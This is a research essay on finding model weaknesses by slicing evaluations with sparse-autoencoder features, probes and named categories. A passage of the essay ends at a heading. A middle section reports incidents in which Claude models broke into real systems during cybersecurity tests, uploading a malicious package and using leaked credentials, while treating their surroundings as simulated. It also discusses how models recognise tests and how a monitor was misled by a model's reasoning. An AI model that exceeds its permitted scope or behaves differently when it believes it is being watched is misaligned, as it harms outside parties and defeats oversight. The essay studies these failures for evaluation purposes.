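Using a smaller SAE to get more sensitive features can miss features that a larger one finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, copied individual features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A feature that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations contained new information, while one that worsened it mostly duplicated the SAE's existing features. In one comparison on GPT-2, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 features had no close match among the smaller SAE's 768. One of the unmatched features responded to the phrase "make sure".

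Larger SAEs add features, but they also merge them. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small SAE has six features for three colours and three shapes, and it uses two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one to represent a blue square. Because training favours few active features, the larger SAE may have no feature for "blue".

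To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE on the features of a first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. They tested whether GPT-4o-mini could pick out the original feature from five options, given only descriptions of its parts. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many of the parts therefore make sense to a reader, although the second SAE explained only 55% of the variation among the original features.

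The features an SAE learns affect which weaknesses an evaluator can detect. Suppose a model does badly on blue objects, and the test has 300 of them. An SAE with a "blue" feature puts all 300 in one slice. An SAE with only combined features splits them into blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles, 100 of each, and all three slices may be too small to establish a gap. Leask and colleagues found no SAE size that suits every purpose and advise users to try several. They studied only two models, neither large.

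Paulo and Belrose found that even SAEs of the same size can learn different features when only their random starting values differ. They also found that features were more stable in SAEs that penalise the total size of the active values than in the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values.

The features that fail to recur may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable features carry most of the information the model uses to predict text, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns. The unstable features also tend to lie in the same regions of the model's activations from run to run, but different SAEs seem to divide each region into different features. An evaluator might therefore get a more stable slice by using the whole region rather than a single feature, though the region would be harder to describe.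 Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the distinct features from several runs, which produced more stable SAEs that explained as much of the variation.

The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Each feature has one direction for detecting it in the activations and another for adding it to the reconstruction. The researchers matched features between the two SAEs twice, once by each direction. In the table, two features are counterparts if both matchings pair them. Counterparts are a close match if both similarities are above 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. ReLU is the older type of SAE, and BatchTopK is a variant of TopK.

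| Training tokens | Counterparts, ReLU | Close matches, ReLU | Counterparts, BatchTopK | Close matches, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

SAEs trained on 25 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million. An SAE can therefore pass the usual quality check and still supply mostly different axes. In one pair of counterpart features with middling similarity, one label described cancer and other medical topics, and the other described mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both labels described comparatives such as those before "than".

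The table doesn't show how well two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens would agree. It may also overstate how well independent SAEs agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the features have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random values.

Standard tests aren't reliable enough for an evaluator to choose an SAE by its scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests, by repeating the tests on the same SAE, using artificial data with known features, and tracking scores during training. Two tests failed badly. One of them measures how well removing a few features corrects a classifier with a deliberately planted bias. On that test, an ideal SAE containing the true features scored below 11 of 35 ordinary ones. At some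 settings, SAEs also scored lower on both tests the longer they trained.

Chanin then trained four similar designs three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish the designs with any confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, from which an evaluator can learn little about whether the features would recur.

### Do the labels describe what the features do?

Labels add another source of error. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined automatically labelled features of Llama 3.1 8B. Some behaved as their labels suggested, including one for sadness and regret and one for lists. But a feature labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin", apparently because both words contain the token "coff". A feature for Morocco responded to "morsel". Another, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences,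 responded to a photographer adjusting the exposure of a shot.

The researchers also found that a single layer had five features with labels about coffee. For each feature, they chose ten terms that fit its label better than the others', such as "WiFi" for café culture. The feature with the matching label responded more strongly than the other four for only two of the five sets of terms. An evaluator who found low scores on all five features might report five weaknesses when there was only one.

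Some errors would be especially misleading in Competency Gaps. A feature labelled as references to climate change was active on 96.67% of tokens, so its performance score would probably be close to the model's overall accuracy, however well the model answered questions about the climate. A feature for "monetary values and financial information" reached a value of 156 on the invisible marker at the start of every text, far above the normal range for words. If it responded to nothing else, its average would be 3.1 in a 50-token question and 0.31 in a 500-token one. Unless the evaluator left out the marker, the score for "monetary values" would mostly reflect the model's performance on short questions.

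Ronge and colleagues looked for problems in a few chosen features, so their examples don't show how common such errors are. Researchers usually estimate that with a test in which one language model writes a label for a feature and another uses the label to predict which new passages will activate it. Chanin found that this test gives nearly the same average score each time, 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. But Chanin couldn't check the test against known features, because the known features in the audit are artificial and have no meaning for a label to describe. A high score may also mean little, since Chanin cites a study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with random features did as well on this test as trained ones.

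Even a perfect label would turn the axis into a named category, such as "polite refusal", because people will read and act on the label. But nobody has defined this category or agreed on what belongs in it, as they would have for a category in an ordinary audit. The label also reflects only the feature's strongest examples, while the performance score includes every input that activates the feature at all.

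| Inputs | Number | Activation of each | Total weight | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusals | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 90% |
| Various other texts | 2,000 | 0.05 | 100 | 40% |

In this made-up case, the label comes from the 20 refusals and describes them correctly. But the other texts have five times as much weight in total, so the feature's score is (20 × 90% + 100 × 40%)/120, or about 48%. The evaluator would report that the model is weak on polite refusals, even though it gets 90% of them right. Reading a random sample of the inputs, drawn in proportion to their weight, would quickly expose the mistake, because about five in six would have nothing to do with refusal.

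## Which safety failures does each choice miss?

Even a stable, accurately labeled axis will miss a failure that depends on a variable the axis doesn't track. For example, slicing safety tests by type of harm won't reveal that a model acts differently when it represents the situation as a simulation.

### Failures that depend on whether the situation seems real

Four of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic examined why in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. Fifteen outside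 systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. The researchers tested how much this mattered by replaying the transcripts up to a chosen point, adding new evidence and letting the model continue.

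| Model | Evidence added | Replays in which the model went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the network was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that it was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

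When there were signs of a real network, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it carried on just as often. When a line stated outright that the network was real, it never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Opus 4.7 had already described its target as real, and its behavior depended on permission instead. The percentages for Opus 4.7 are consistent with 48 replays per row, so 69% and 67% differ by a single replay, and the test could have missed a real effect of 15 points.

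All seven rows belong to one harm category, cyberattacks on outsiders, so slicing by harm would average them together. Many standard tests are organised by harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has separate results for child safety, self-harm, election integrity and malicious coding, among others, along with a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Adding a "seems real" category would help with some models, but it would have missed Opus 4.7's dependence on permission.

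Suppose two models take 80% of their tests to be simulated, whatever the harm category, but only 2% of their real tasks.

| | Harmful actions when the situation seems simulated | Harmful actions when it seems real | Rate in every test category | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 5% | 33% | 5.7% |
| Model B | 5% | 40% | 12% | 39.3% |

Model B looks safer than Model A in every harm category, yet in real use it does harm about seven times as often. Researchers mostly worry about models like B, which behave well when they recognise a test, but the incidents look more like Model A. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in all of those runs it described either the environment or the people in it as fake. Those descriptions were correct, so it is hard to say how often it would do the same to a target it took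 to be real.

### Can test recognition itself be an axis?

An evaluator could slice by test recognition directly if there were a good way to measure it. Models often don't mention it, so researchers look for it in the activations. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a tool that turns activations into short descriptions in plain language. After removing scenarios that mentioned testing, the researchers found signs of test recognition in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly turns in which it said nothing about a test. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work, they found seven cases (0.3%). The share is higher when counted by conversation, as roughly 29% of the test conversations contained some unspoken recognition. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 also reports significant rates of test recognition,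 which the model doesn't always put into words.

Alignment scores were not obviously different in the scenarios that ranked highest on this measure of unspoken recognition. But when the researchers suppressed the directions associated with tests and monitoring in an early version of the model, misaligned behaviour rose modestly. Cooperation with human misuse increased the most, while the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. Comparing scenarios can miss this kind of effect because the scenarios differ in many other ways.

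A single rate of test recognition may also combine recognition of different kinds of tests. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates remarks about ability tests from remarks about safety tests. Both are associated with more refusals, but the overall rate can change while the rate for safety tests changes differently or stays the same.

The simplest way to read recognition from activations is a probe. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. If a(x) is the activation at the last token of prompt x, the probe's direction and score are

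v = average of [a(real user) − a(evaluator)], and s(x) = a(x) · v / ‖v‖,

so a low score means that the prompt resembles an evaluation. In all six models they tested, the best layer separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7. But the scores barely matched what the models wrote about being tested, with correlations below 0.19. That comparison is weak evidence of a mismatch, because at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of test recognition at all and left little variation to match.

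A probe may also detect a simpler property of a prompt instead of whether the prompt is a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that prompt length and special characters could not explain its probe's results, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.60 against 0.82 for the probe. Question format is harder to rule out. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages. When she rewrote real users' messages as multiple-choice questions and word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations.

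Training on both layouts in both contexts reduced this to 7.2%. The new probe also detected every conversational test prompt, while the old one detected none. However, these prompts all came from one dataset, so the probe may have learned to detect that dataset.

These studies don't record whether the model recognised each prompt as a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, created such a record by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. With a prompt that reminded it of this role, the model marked 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but only 5.0% of the harmful requests in the safety benchmark HarmBench. It also marked 14.8% of messages from real users. Sorting prompts by whether they come from a test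 is therefore a poor substitute for sorting them by whether the model takes them for one.

Donnelly and colleagues tried ten probes and two other families of methods on this model's activations, and none predicted the mark reliably. For now, replaying a transcript with edited evidence finds such failures more dependably than slicing by a measure of recognition. During the PyPI incident, Anthropic's activation reader detected a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated. The researchers treat this as weak evidence because such tools can produce unfounded output.

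### Cues that nobody would think to list

The replays also revealed influences that few people would have listed as test categories. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, in 55% with one turn in between, and in 40% with three. The model also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when asked in a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise.

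Another such cue affected one of the monitors that Anthropic tried on the incidents. This monitor, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the accompanying reasoning, which described everything as simulated, and about 50% when the researchers removed that reasoning.

Once someone suspects a cue like this, it works well as a named category, because anyone can count the turns since the last reminder. But such a cue is hard to suspect in the first place. Anthropic, for example, had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signals about realism with a task that had no permitted solution. A perceptual space would probably not help either, since few readers would notice where the reminder appeared.

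Internal features can expose a pattern before anyone has named it, and the clearest example here comes from robotics. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They ran it on ten simulated household tasks from 50 starting positions each, and it succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 attempts. They then trained an SAE with 2,048 features on its activations and tested whether the features could predict failure on 95 held-out attempts.

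The AUC was 0.81 for the features and 0.80 for the raw activations. Both figures are probably inflated, because successful attempts end early and almost any attempt still running near the time limit will fail. Rogers and colleagues therefore estimated each failure's point of no return, after which the robot had at most a 10% chance of recovering. Before that point, the AUC was 0.71 for the features (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79) and 0.65 for the raw activations (0.57 to 0.74). The features contain information about failure, but the study doesn't establish that they predict it better than raw activations.

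An alarm based on the features would also be hard to use. At one threshold, it gave a timely warning for 88% of failures but went off in 64% of successful attempts. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 14% of successful attempts, but it also cut timely warnings to 33% of failures.

The features are more useful for describing failures. Of the 30 attempts that activated feature 480 most strongly, 29 failed. They came from four tasks, and the robot was typically standing almost still beside the object it was supposed to move. Slicing by task would have spread this pattern over four slices.

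However, the tasks may explain part of the association. The robot succeeded in 12% of its attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a feature that merely responded to moka pots would pick out mostly failures. Comparing failures with successes within each task would be a better test. Feature labels were a problem here too. The automatically generated labels had an average AUC of 0.76 for predicting when their features were active, but a label about a gripper approaching a pot scored 0.42, worse than guessing.

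### Hazards the model doesn't represent

A domain expert can sometimes name a hazard that the model doesn't represent. Suppose a model recommends the malaria drug primaquine to 1,000 patients, and 50 of them have an inherited enzyme deficiency that makes the drug dangerous. If the model's activations are no different for those 50, they will make up about 5% of any slice based on its features, so each slice will have about the same 5% error rate as the whole group. A pharmacist who knows about the deficiency can group those 50 patients and find an error rate of 100%.

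Sohoni and colleagues argue that groups with unequal accuracy must have different activations. Their argument assumes that the right answer is the same for both groups, so it doesn't apply to this example, where the model is wrong because it treats everyone alike.

The radiologist who separated collapsed lungs with and without chest drains showed what expert knowledge can add. But a drain is visible in the image, so a perceptual space might also pick out a hazard like that, though not an enzyme deficiency that leaves no mark on a photograph.

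It is hard to prove that a model has no representation of something, because a search can also fail when the method is wrong. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as an evaluation, though anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have identified them as test prompts. Llama may not represent these prompts as tests, or the probes may use the wrong direction. Devbunova notes that the probes in the 2025 study, by contrast, consistently flagged safety benchmarks.

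A model can also have a concept and fail to use it. When Anthropic replayed key moments of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. But when researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it didn't cover such a system. A "permission" feature might therefore have been inactive during the attack. If so, a slice of the inputs that activated it would have left out the worst behaviour. A person can avoid this problem by checking each target against the written scope of the task.

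### Failures that come from the arrangement of agents

The failures so far depend on the input or on how the model handles it. But companies increasingly run several copies of a model as a team, which can produce a different result than one copy would on the same task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers couldn't message one another.

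In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to catch 95%. Even if it treated only those 27, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

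With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. We can therefore infer little about how a team will do on one task from how it did on another.

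Slicing the inputs can't reveal these gaps, because the inputs were the same. An evaluator has to slice the runs by how the agents were organised, which is a named category but describes the set-up rather than the question. Features that describe the task would miss the gaps too. Features recorded while each agent works might detect an agent dismissing a problem as somebody else's, but Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test this.

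They did look for that behaviour in the transcripts. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Across the five models, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a scale from 0 to 1. After the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference was 0.039, so the three behaviours account for

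(0.241 − 0.039)/0.241 ≈ 84%

of it. The true share may be lower. The language model that labelled the transcripts knew each run's final score, which could have influenced whether it saw a discovery or a fix, although its instructions required a quotation as evidence. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently in teams.

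### Rare failures inside a good slice

An evaluator can choose the right axis and still overlook a severe failure because it is rare. In July 2026, Anthropic first reported on its review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. This slice was well chosen, but it contained only three break-in incidents, involving six runs in total, or one in 23,501. If each run scored 1 for safe behaviour and 0 for a break-in, the average score would be 99.996%.

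At that rate, an evaluator who tested 1,000 inputs from the slice would have about a 4% chance of seeing at least one failure. To have a 95% chance, they would need to test about 70,000 inputs (solving 1 − (1 − 1/23,501)ⁿ = 0.95 for n).

Srinivasan and colleagues report the 10th percentile of their safety scores as well as the mean, which helps detect failures that affect a tenth of the runs. The 10th percentile wouldn't register one failure in 23,501 runs. A separate count of severe events would include it, if somebody could find it. Anthropic's July search for runs with internet access missed some transcripts, including one that contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and looked more closely at 9.2 million of them, but found no other incidents as severe.

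Whether a failure is rare depends on the slice. Break-ins were extremely rare among runs with possible internet access, but severely harmful actions were common in the simulated exercise, where the task was impossible within its stated limits. Part of the difference is artificial, because the software running that exercise was set up to provoke bad behaviour. Still, an evaluator who knew the conditions of the incidents in advance could use a narrower slice around them and find such failures with far fewer tests.

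### When training changes the ruler

In the simulated exercise, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Anthropic counted actions, so the comparison doesn't depend on any model's internal features. Comparing versions by those features is riskier, because training can change them along with the behaviour.

Heidari and colleagues tracked the "evaluation or real user" direction through the training of two Olmo models, whose developers publish intermediate versions. The direction changed most between the base model and the first fine-tuned version, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one. It then hardly changed, with similarities of at least 0.998 between the later versions.

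Suppose each test shifts the old model's activations by 10 units along its test-recognition direction, and the new model's by 10 units along a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to the old one. The old probe will measure a shift of 10 in the old model and 7.2 in the new one. If the evaluator counts anything above 8 as test recognition, the measured rate will fall from 100% to zero, even though the new model responds to tests just as strongly.

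Fitting a new probe to each version avoids this error but can introduce another, since the old probe might track recognition while the new one tracks the layout of the question. SAE features have the same problem, and they can change even when only the SAE is retrained. Heidari and colleagues' finding suggests that an old probe may be safe to reuse between late versions of one model, but they didn't test whether it would carry over to a model trained from scratch.

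Measures based on what a model writes can drift too. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified the test in 45.5% of cases, up from 12.5%. Recognition therefore appears to have fallen by the first measure but risen by the second. Even results from a fixed set of questions in named categories can change in meaning, because a newer model may recognise more of the questions as tests.

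In the table, "shown" marks entries based on an experiment or a documented case, and "inferred" marks entries based only on reasoning from how the axis works.

| Type of failure | Named categories | Perceptual space | Internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on whether the situation seems real | Shown: one harm category hides large differences | Inferred: misses it unless people and the model judge realism alike | Shown: readings contain some signal but are unreliable |
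| Depends on an unlisted cue | Shown: pre-release tests missed the conditions of the incidents | Inferred: finds only cues that people notice | Shown for one robot model: a feature picked out stalled attempts. Inferred for language models |
| Hazard the model doesn't represent | Shown for chest drains: an expert can name a group that the labels omit | Inferred: finds it only if it is visible | Inferred: cannot isolate it |
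| Depends on the arrangement of agents | Shown: appears when runs are sliced by arrangement. Inputs alone cannot reveal it | Inferred: misses it | Inferred: features of the task miss it. Features of working agents are untested |
| Rare and severe | Shown: the average hides it | Inferred: the average hides it | Inferred: the average hides it |

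## How can an evaluator use both kinds of axis?

Internal features and embeddings can point to failures that nobody thought to look for, but people can only act on a failure they can describe. An evaluator can therefore search with one kind of axis and confirm with the other:

1. Set aside part of the test data, and search the rest for features or clusters on which the model often fails.
2. Turn each finding into a written description that somebody else could apply.
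3. Collect all the set-aside inputs that fit the description, or a random sample of them.
4. Compare the model's error rate on those inputs with its error rate on the others.

Suppose an evaluator has 20,000 questions with known answers and searches 10,000 of them for features that are active when the model does badly. One such feature is labelled "dates and durations", and most of the questions that activate it most strongly ask how much time passed between two dates. The evaluator writes down that narrower description and looks for questions that fit it in the other 10,000. If such questions make up 2% of the data, there will be about 200.

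*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for dropping the feature once an evaluator has a description of it. SAEs have done poorly in tests where the researchers already had a concept in mind. On 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained on the model's raw activations. In another test, with 500 concepts, asking a language model whether a text contained the concept worked better than using the SAE. One likely cause is that an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations. But SAEs are good for listing concepts that nobody has thought of, which neither a classifier nor a prompt can do.

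### From a feature to a description

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a search method developed by Movva and colleagues. They compute SAE features for each text and fit a regression that keeps only the few features that best predict some outcome. A language model then describes how texts that strongly activate each feature differ from texts that don't activate it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites one of the resulting descriptions, "mentions issues related to food safety", which predicted lower restaurant ratings. To search for failures, an evaluator would use "the model got this wrong" as the outcome.

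In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach to compare chat models. They passed the models' answers to 1,000 prompts through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 features, then looked for features that were active in more of one model's answers than in any other's. A language model summarised the top 200 features as at most ten hypotheses, and a judge model checked every answer against each hypothesis. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than other models. Using language models alone to generate hypotheses cost two to eight times as much and revealed smaller differences on average.

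The judge applied the written hypothesis, so a bad feature label couldn't distort the final count. But the judge read the same answers that had suggested the hypothesis, so the differences still need checking on answers to new prompts. About 4,000 of the features had no label, perhaps because the company that released the SAE had removed many harmful features. A search with that SAE could miss the failures safety evaluators care about most.

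A description has to be specific enough that it could be shown to be wrong. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to screen features, and instructs it to reject those whose strongest activations have unrelated meanings and to be wary of labels such as "things" or "important words". "Questions with difficult terms" is also too vague, because two people would collect different questions. It helps to decide borderline cases in advance, such as whether a question about someone's age counts as a question about the time between two dates.

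Hypotheses can also come from sources other than features and clusters. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for failures in object detectors using two such sources. A language model listed conditions that would probably make the task hard, and a second procedure built hypotheses from captions of the images. The score was the share of a slice's top ten members that belonged to a known failing group. The first source alone scored 0.62, the second 0.21, and the two together 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. The language model's general knowledge accounted for most of the combined score, but the captions added failures that it had missed.

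The method's 102 sentence hypotheses also covered 90% of the known failing groups, while HiBug2 needed 3,666 tag combinations to cover 71%. A description such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck" is hard to express as a set of tags. Testing fewer hypotheses also makes each one easier to confirm, because the correction for multiple tests is milder.

### Collecting the inputs that fit

A keyword search can miss most of the examples that belong in a slice. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) studied a set of hotel reviews and found that the word "location" appeared in only 6% of the reviews about location. A longer list of phrases, written after reading many of the reviews, matched only 65% of those about location.

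The tool SemSlicer turns a written criterion into a yes-or-no question for a language model, such as "Is the text related to Muslims?" A strong model (GPT-4 in the tests) answers the question for eight examples, and a cheaper model uses those examples to label the whole dataset. Labelling 6,000 comments cost an estimated $1.69, or $9.56 when a person helped to write the question, compared with $432 for crowdworkers.

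Yang and colleagues compared SemSlicer's results with 26 slices whose members were already known. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of collected inputs that belong) with recall (the share of members collected). The average was 71.6% without human help and 75.9% with it. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, the score stayed below 60% even with help. Some of the apparent mistakes there were probably correct. The researchers read 40 comments that SemSlicer had supposedly included by mistake and judged that 24 belonged. The models in this test are several generations old, so a current one would probably do better.

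Imperfect slices can still reveal a weakness. Seven of the 26 slices had significantly lower accuracy than their dataset as a whole, and SemSlicer's versions revealed all seven, with one false alarm. But inputs that don't belong in a slice shrink the measured gap. A toxicity classifier was 87.3% accurate on comments that crowdworkers had marked as mentioning women, which was 6.2 points below its overall accuracy. On SemSlicer's version of the slice, the gap was 4.1 points.

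Missing inputs are harder to notice. Suppose SemSlicer finds only 150 of the 200 date questions. The 50 it misses are spread among about 9,800 rejected questions, so a random sample of 100 rejected questions will probably contain none of them. The evaluator is likely to find some by reading the rejected questions that activate the original feature. The labelling model shouldn't see the tested model's answers, or it may be more inclined to include questions whose answers look wrong.

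Active slice discovery can help find patterns that are easier to recognise than to put into words. A person confirms whether selected examples belong to the slice, and a classifier trained on the answers selects the examples it is least certain about for the person to check next. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tested this on online comments, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B and existing labels in place of a person's answers. The table gives the best results for a slice called "disagree", based on readers' reactions to comments. An SVM (support vector machine) is a simpler classifier than a neural network.

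| Input to the classifier | Classifier | Labels used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embeddings | Neural network | 250 | 85.8% |
| Raw embeddings | SVM | 3,500 | 81.0% |
| SAE features | Neural network | 1,460 | 82.2% |
| SAE features | SVM | 1,000 | 83.0% |

SAE features helped the SVM, but the best result came from a neural network that used raw embeddings and needed careful tuning. All four figures are the highest accuracy reached on the test data, so they are somewhat inflated. Accuracy also depends on how common the slice is. If it contained 20% of the comments, a classifier that always predicted "no" would be 80% accurate.

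A few hundred labels were enough to learn identity slices such as "female" and "christian" with high accuracy, but accuracy on the reaction slices "disagree" and "sad" improved little with fewer than 1,000. Comments about an identity tend to share words, while comments that people disagree with can be about almost anything. Unfortunately, an evaluator could probably have collected the slices with shared words by using a written criterion, without labeling any examples.

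The examples that people label in this process are not a fair sample of the slice, because they were selected from the inputs the classifier was uncertain about. To measure the error rate, the evaluator should run the finished classifier on the set-aside data, draw a random sample of the inputs it accepts, and check by hand whether they belong in the slice.

### How many inputs does it take?

Suppose the model gets 10% of ordinary questions wrong and the evaluator wants to be able to detect a slice with an error rate of 20%. With equal groups, the number of inputs needed in each is

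n = [z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average, 15%. z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z_β is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This gives (0.990 + 0.421)²/0.1² ≈ 199. If the evaluator tests 20 hypotheses with a Bonferroni correction, the significance threshold falls to 0.25%, z_α rises to 3.02, and the result rises to about 379.

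| Hypotheses tested | Inputs in each of two equal groups | Inputs in a slice that is 2% of the data, compared with all the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 88 |
| 20 | 379 | 160 |

The last column is lower because the error rate on thousands of other inputs is known quite precisely. The 200 date questions are therefore enough even for 20 hypotheses, if a computer can grade all 10,000 answers. If a person has to grade them, equal groups need far fewer grades in total.

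Smaller gaps and impure slices both raise the number of inputs needed. Distinguishing a 15% error rate from a 10% one takes about 686 inputs per group for a single hypothesis. If a quarter of the inputs collected for a slice don't belong and have the ordinary 10% error rate, a true rate of 20% will show up as 17.5%, and the number needed per group rises from 199 to about 330. Reading the collected inputs and removing the wrong ones may take less work than grading more.

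The evaluator can also measure the error rate on new inputs that activate the original feature, and compare the two results.

| Gap on new inputs that activate the feature | Gap on new inputs that fit the description | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The weakness is real and the description fits it |
| Yes | No | The weakness is real, but the description is wrong or too broad |
| No | Yes | The description found a weakness that the feature doesn't track |
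| No | No | The finding was a product of the search, or there were too few inputs |

Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study often produced hypotheses that would fail in the second column. A revised description counts as a new hypothesis and needs new data. In a case study by Yang and colleagues, a researcher asked for texts about gender, saw that many merely contained gendered pronouns, and realised they were actually interested in power imbalances. Such a change is harmless while the evaluator is still searching, but once the evaluator has seen the scores, it is another attempt to find a gap.

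GH-ESD avoids a sharp boundary between inputs that fit and inputs that don't. A vision-language model answers whether a region of an image fits the hypothesis, and the method converts the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" into a match score,

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

If "yes" scores 2 higher than "no", c is 0.88. The method then tests whether errors become more common as c rises. This test confirmed that detectors mistook truck-like dumpsters for trucks. It rejected a hypothesis about very distant cars because the trend was inconsistent, and was inconclusive for cars hidden by trees because there were too few of them.

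However, the main version of the test sorts the regions by match score, fits a line within each of many overlapping windows, and keeps the steepest slope. The steepest of many slopes will often be positive even when there is no real trend. The researchers' alternative, a rank correlation with a correction for multiple tests, worked about as well and is easier to defend. Their benchmark also made false alarms less likely, because they replaced every prediction outside the known failing groups with the right answer. GH-ESD verifies its hypotheses on the same data it searches, so an evaluator would still need to set some data aside for verification.

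### Retesting after an update

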